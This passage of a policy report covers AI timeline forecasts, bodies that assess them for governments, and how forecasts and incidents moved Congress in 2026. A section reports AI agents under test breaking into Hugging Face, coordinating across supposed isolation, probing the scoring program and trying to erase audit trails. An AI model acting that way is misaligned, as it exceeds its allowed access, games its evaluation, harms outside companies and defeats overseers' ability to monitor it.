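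The review rates trends in computing power and investment as the most robust evidence, along with the general movement of timelines towards earlier dates. It rates particular dates as the least robust. This ranking is sensible, though investment deserves a lower rating. As the review points out, the companies that spend the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, and each may be spending out of fear of the others.

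The review's main advice is to plan for several possible futures, including very early AGI, and to decide in advance what evidence would lead to a change of plan. One example of such evidence is AI automating more than half of AI research. But the review warns against automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any single one.

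The researchers corrected many mistakes in the text that language models had drafted for them, but some remain. In one chapter they attribute a definition about "most human professions" to the AI Impacts survey, while in another they correctly attribute it to an earlier survey by other people. The error matters because wording can shift a median forecast by 69 years.

### Policies that do not depend on a date

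Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to rely less on forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly no matter how fast the models improve. Because they accept that they could be wrong, they recommend policies that would be useful whether or not they are right. They group these under "resilience": better defences against cyberattacks, reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

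They are much more critical of policies that make sense only under one view of the future. Restricting advanced models to a few trusted companies, for example, might help if superintelligence were near. If it were not, the restrictions would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development also see little use in arguing about exact timelines, but because they believe the danger is already close enough to act on, whether it is two years away or five.

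The two sides disagree over dates but agree on some policies. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the *AI 2027* team for the magazine Asterisk. Both sides supported transparency from AI companies and wanted governments to get better at tracking what the companies do. Narayanan and Kokotajlo both commented on drafts of the RAND review, which recommends much the same.

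The best reply is that policies take time to prepare. Suppose an unemployment scheme for workers displaced by AI takes four years to design, legislate and set up, and that officials would get one year's warning from the labour market. If they wait for the warning, workers will be without the scheme for three years. In general, if preparation takes L years and the warning comes w years ahead, the government must start

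L − w years before the warning,

and it needs a forecast to know when that is. Waiting for evidence is safe only when w is at least as long as L. The warning can be short. Given the seven months between OpenAI's first High and first Critical ratings for cyberattacks, work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build would have had to begin almost a year before the High rating.

Forecast dates also affect how much a government should spend on policies that everyone supports. A ministry with a fixed budget may have to choose between training more AI evaluators, who will be ready in five years, and paying a high price to hire the few who already exist. Training is the better investment if dangerous systems are ten years away, but it is almost useless if they are two years away. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much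 time they thought they had.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to begin with expertise and incident reports, which will be useful on almost any timeline. Their approach works less well for large projects with long lead times, where officials need at least a rough range of dates, though not the single year that usually makes headlines. A useful three-year project should not be abandoned just because the median forecast has moved to two years away, since half of the probability lies after the median.

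### Bodies that assess forecasts for governments

Governments have created several bodies to help them assess AI forecasts. The most established produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. They can therefore publish quickly and describe disagreements without negotiating over them. By contrast, governments must approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

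The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report considers it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This range is honest, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Yearly publication also turned out to be too slow. After the first full edition in January 2025, the team had to issue two updates that autumn because the models had improved so much. A new edition describes what has changed since the last one but does not systematically score earlier expectations.

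The United Nations General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or employer. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Each year the panel must summarize existing research for a meeting of governments, the first of which the Assembly scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel may not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It can assess other people's forecasts but is not instructed to track how accurate they turn out to be.

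Britain's AI Security Institute measures AI capabilities itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on about two years of tests, found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. It also found that the length of cyber task that models could manage was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 the institute found that newer models had exceeded that trend. Comparing new results with an earlier trend is close to scoring a forecast, but a trend is a forecast only if someone predicts that it will continue. The institute's tests also cover only the abilities that its staff have thought to measure.

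The US defence committee on AGI has the most direct instructions to look ahead. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its co-chairs. According to the text of section 1535 on AGORA, the other members include:

- the second-highest officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and of the National Guard Bureau;
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget;
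- the department's chief digital and AI officer;
- representatives of the military departments, defence innovation centres and other parts of the department, as the secretary chooses.

The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI. It must also analyse where the technology is heading, what adversaries may do with it, how it would affect commanders, and how to defend against it. Finally, it must produce a strategy that keeps human decision-making in place as far as practical and sets out the money, staff and infrastructure required. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the committee among the group's successes.

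The secretary of defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The main part of the report must be unclassified and public, but it can have a classified annex. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

No known public record shows that the committee has been set up or has met. Six days after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described it as something the act directs the secretary to create. The Pentagon may have created it without an announcement, since most members work in the same building and the law does not require them to publish minutes. But there is some reason to doubt the department's capacity. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a different office, which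 oversees the military's use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. If the committee exists and has kept to the timetable, it will have met about three times before its report is due.

| Body | Who writes the text | How it handles disagreement | Does it score past forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under Bengio | Describes it, and sets out several futures | No |
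| UN scientific panel | Its 40 members | Members settle the text; governments do not approve it | Not part of its mandate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff | Relies mainly on its own measurements | Not formally, but it rechecks its trends |
| US defence committee | Senior defence officials | The law provides no procedure | The law does not require it |

None of these bodies keeps a public record of which forecasters have been right. The defence committee could hardly keep one, because it will close 11 months after its report is due, before most forecasts it might rely on can be checked. The European AI Office is better placed because it should still exist when the estimated dates that developers give it under the EU's code of practice arrive. If it compared those estimates with what happened, regulators would have a record of how well each developer predicts its own models, which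 they now lack.

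## Whether forecasts or incidents move opinion and legislatures

A forecast, accurate or not, can influence a law only if voters or legislators respond to it. Researchers can test whether people respond by showing some of them a warning or a predicted date and comparing their answers with those of people who saw neither. Few have done this for AI, and even fewer have studied officials. In 2026, the US Congress heard several alarming forecasts within weeks of a serious AI incident, and the order of events gives some idea of what legislators were responding to.

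### Experiments on warnings and dates

In 2024 two political scientists in Zurich tested whether warnings about human extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

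People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

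One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, that many tests would produce three or four "significant" results by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the result just missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

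The participants answered immediately after reading a few headlines, so the experiments show little about how hearing the same warning for years affects people. The headlines also varied the kind of danger but not when it would occur.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast affects opinion. In their experiment, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), 2,440 American adults read one of three forecasts of when "transformative AI" would cause job losses (2026, 2030 or 2060) or were in a control group. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the three forecasts were combined, reading any of them increased concern about unemployment but not support for these policies.

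ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about job losses in the coming decade than the 2026 forecast did. Menon and Zhang suspect that many people found the 2026 date hard to believe. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, instead says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. Any effect on worry was therefore small, and both accounts agree that policy preferences hardly changed.

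This is awkward for campaigners who think a near date will win support for new laws. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a commentary on a public opinion poll, argues that if people expect human-level AI within five years, policymakers should expect more support for legislation. That may be true of people who came to this view over time, but telling people an early date seems to have much less effect. Groups can also differ in their attitudes to AI without differing much in the dates they expect. In a Swedish poll, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), education and gender strongly predicted people's attitudes to AI but had no significant correlation with when they expected it to reach various milestones.

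Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, and people might respond differently to a forecast that a catastrophe will come soon. They also didn't vary who made the forecast, and a researcher who has just resigned from an AI company may be more convincing than a paragraph in a survey.

The closest thing to an experiment on officials is Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails gave expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the control emails only described the think tank. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. According to The Living Library, one story was about competition with China and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. LSE's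 *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that offices responded equally well to economic and ethical arguments, regardless of party.

Engagement here meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or signing up for a webinar, which is a much smaller step than voting for a bill. The percentages also depend on the starting rate. If 30 offices in every 1,000 would have clicked anyway, a story brought in about ten more. Still, the experiment suggests that a single concrete case can get an official's attention at least as well as expert information can. Surveys of officials mostly record what they expect or support, not what changed their minds. Researchers could compare forecasts with incidents directly by sending some offices a forecast that AGI will arrive early, some a forecast that it will arrive late, and some an account of a real AI failure.

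### The distraction objection

In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article objects that warnings from rich countries overlook people in poorer ones, where disinformation was doing damage before chatbots.

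Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about biased algorithms. The concern that future risks displace present ones is stronger for institutions. A person can become more worried about both, but a committee with ten days for hearings cannot spend six on extinction and six on facial recognition. Testing bodies face the same limit, and their early choices can shape later ones because the specialists they hire will advise the next government. If those specialists all focus on extinction, people who lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm will have nobody to speak for them. Companies may also prefer a focus on future harms, which do not require them to compensate anyone today.

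Surveys of the public cannot settle how forecasts affect agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, describes those effects as an open question, though it says Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against distraction in individuals.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes, step by step, the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. One step is the claim that this talk increased investment in AI, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the talk and the investment. Even if the warnings did attract money, a critic would still have to show that present harms got less attention as a result.

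The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute fits the objection fairly well, because the institute kept its work on loss of control and dropped its work on bias. Congress's record fits it less well. In September 2026, in the week that warnings of extinction alarmed many members, the Speaker of the House planned a vote on a data-centre bill but on nothing broader about AI. On 1 December a House subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is "improving American lives", according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that members have promised for 2027. The latest entries concern Nvidia's chips, surveillance by government contractors and Google's treatment of schools that disable its AI.

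These are only a few examples, but they suggest that, in Congress at least, present harms compete for time with the promotion of AI as well as with talk of catastrophe. A proper test would count hearing days, staff and budget lines by topic before and after the warnings of September 2026.

### From the attack on Hugging Face to the new Congress

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The research group METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents also tried to erase their audit trails, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Hugging Face disclosed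 the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their reports on 26 August.

Warnings and political responses followed quickly:

- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, who has left Anthropic after four months, writes that AI's builders believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then call for urgent action.
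- 9 September: Members propose a federal AI agency, a special session of Congress and urgent talks with China. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal write to OpenAI about the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.
- 14 September: Some House Democrats ask the Speaker to delay the coming recess until Congress passes safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports. The House leaves for the recess anyway.
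- Mid-September: Geoffrey Hinton, by now a Nobel laureate, tells members in a closed briefing that they have "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act.
- 29 September: Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House.
- 30 September: Daniel Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs.
- 4 October: Trump names Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reports.
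- 23 October: Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months.
- 3 November: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 20 November: Senator John Hickenlooper has asked both candidates for Senate majority leader to create a select committee on AI, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports.

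The forecasts in this list are about different things. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He did not say that superintelligence would exist by then. Coxon described a belief about extinction, and Hinton estimated how long legislators had to act. A legislator who heard all three could easily have concluded that experts expected catastrophe in 2028.

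### What prompted the proposals

The timing suggests that the attack alone did not move Congress. Coxon posted his warning nearly eight weeks after the public learned of the attack and 13 days after the detailed reports came out. The burst of proposals came the next day. Until that week, many legislators had thought of AI mainly in connection with unpopular data centres, according to Sanger and Volz. Part of the delay may be because Congress usually spends August away from Washington.

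Coxon's resignation can explain why so many members spoke up at once, but some of their ideas were older than Coxon's warning. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had discussed a select committee with the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before. Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of the most detailed bills on advanced models, in June, before the attack.

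The attack had more influence on what members investigated and sought to regulate. Hawley opened an inquiry into it. He and Senator Chris Murphy also backed a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A committee can demand records and question the people involved in a past incident, but for a forecast about 2028 it can only call expert witnesses, who may disagree.

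Forecasters told legislators why a break-in at one company mattered to the whole country. Kokotajlo described the attackers as a swarm of about a thousand, then predicted that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl". Without such interpretations, legislators might have treated the attack as another corporate security failure.

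How far an incident should change an official's mind depends on what the official believed beforehand. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that forecasters are right about AI systems soon escaping human control. Suppose also that an attack like this one had a 60% chance of happening by now if they are right, and a 15% chance if they are wrong. After the attack, her belief should rise to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%.

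A colleague who started at 1% would reach only about 4%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how years of forecasts could matter even if they produced no laws at the time. In July, people who had come to take the warnings somewhat seriously had more reason to be alarmed than firm sceptics did.

Members of Congress reacted differently to Coxon's predictions. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". Menon and Zhang suspected a similar reaction among their participants, who may have discounted the earliest date because it seemed implausible. Senator Ted Cruz called the risks "scary stuff" but also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with campaign groups. Coxon said leaving was his own decision.

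Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, seem to have defined a future technology partly by what existing systems could do. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got into secured systems.

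The heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about extinction more than three years before Coxon's forecast, and Congress had already heard executives testify about catastrophic risks. Coxon's warning differed in who delivered it and when. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times republished, that most politicians had never heard from a researcher. Coxon had also given up shares in Anthropic, and he spoke soon after an incident that made his warning easier to believe. One case cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

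### Elections and rivalry with China

Coxon posted his warning eight weeks before an election, so members also had to consider what voters thought. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A single poll does not show whether the attack or the forecasts had changed anyone's mind. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question did not separate fear of losing control of AI from annoyance about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests many were thinking about what companies were building nearby.

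The presidential election explains some of the later proposals better than any forecast does. Hickenlooper told his party's leaders that they had "a two-year audition" before the election, with AI safety as one of three priorities. He also complained that Congress had made too little progress since 2023. By contrast, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) justifies a committee like the one he supports by citing the danger of automated AI research, the milestone in Kokotajlo's forecast.

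Rivalry with China explains much of the federal government's reluctance. When asked on 10 September whether he was concerned about human extinction, Trump said he was not, and that he was concerned about what would happen "if we don’t win AI". A former official told Sanger and Volz that officials who wanted to do more about safety feared "getting ahead of the president". But the rivalry can also be an argument for limits. IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that Representative Khanna called the next two years decisive for the race with China and proposed a treaty with a global pause on AGI. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead in the meantime.

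Neither competition with China nor the election explains why proposals multiplied on 9 September in particular. The election date had long been fixed, and the competition was no more intense that week than the week before. These pressures better explain which proposals went forward afterwards. Leaders who opposed regulation controlled the agenda until January, and members had an obvious reason to promise action to worried voters before then.

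### What was law by December 2026

Years of forecasts produced very little federal law. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but no major safety law followed. Congress did create the defence committee on AGI in December 2025. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by 14 September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

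In early December there was still no clear consensus on what a federal safety law should contain, according to the Associated Press. The measures that had advanced furthest mostly concerned data centres and China.

| Measure | Main provisions | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence committee on AGI | Officials study forecasts and prepare a strategy | Law since December 2025 |
| Executive order | Developers may submit new models for a 30-day safety review | Signed in early summer 2026; voluntary |
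| White House accord | Internal and external auditors assess safety | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Commerce Department rule | Restricts Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | Issued on 16 November |
| Chip limits in the annual defence bill | Tighter controls on exports to China | Under negotiation on 1 December |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Permits for data centres and protection against higher electricity bills | Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it |
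| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and emergency orders to stop dangerous models | Proposed in June; under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause until a new agency exists | Proposed in September |
| Select committee or commission on AI | Members or experts prepare legislation | Proposed |

The executive order came early in the summer, probably too soon for the July attack to have prompted it. It also exempts models that developers release openly. The White House accord came after the attack and the warnings, and it leaves room for later regulation. But it calls for companies to arrange their own audits, which suited a president who favoured what he called "self-policing". The accord is therefore weak evidence that the warnings changed his policy.

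The chip rule came out during a scandal over whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. An incident can apparently lead to a binding rule within weeks if both parties already recognise the danger and a government department already has the power to act. Neither was fully true of rogue AI agents. No department had clear authority over them, and many Republicans thought strict rules would help China.

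Baird's own examples also suggest that incidents move Congress further than forecasts do. After the Cold War, a commission recommended that American intelligence agencies pay more attention to international terrorism, years before most people took the threat seriously. Congress made major reforms to the agencies only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the earlier warning may have made the reformers' arguments easier to accept.

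A commission would also have little time if Hinton is right. If the new Congress set up Baird's commission in January 2027, the month it convenes, the first report would be due in July, about two months before Hinton's year ends. Kokotajlo's forecast allows more time. If he is right, there is roughly an even chance that Congress will have to deal with automated AI research by the end of 2028, days before its term ends and the next Congress can act.

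Creating a select committee may itself take time. Supporters say that AI affects too many areas for any existing committee, and the senior Democrat who doubted Coxon liked the idea because the new panel could "do that work for me". But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a caucus that plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents, but it cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

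Even with their new majorities, Democrats cannot override a Trump veto alone. If every member votes, they need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they must win over up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Such a majority is possible on some AI questions, since 73 senators voted to advance the data centre bill. Finding one on frontier models will be harder. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to cover AI systems that help build their successors, but its Republican author has not yet agreed to her changes.
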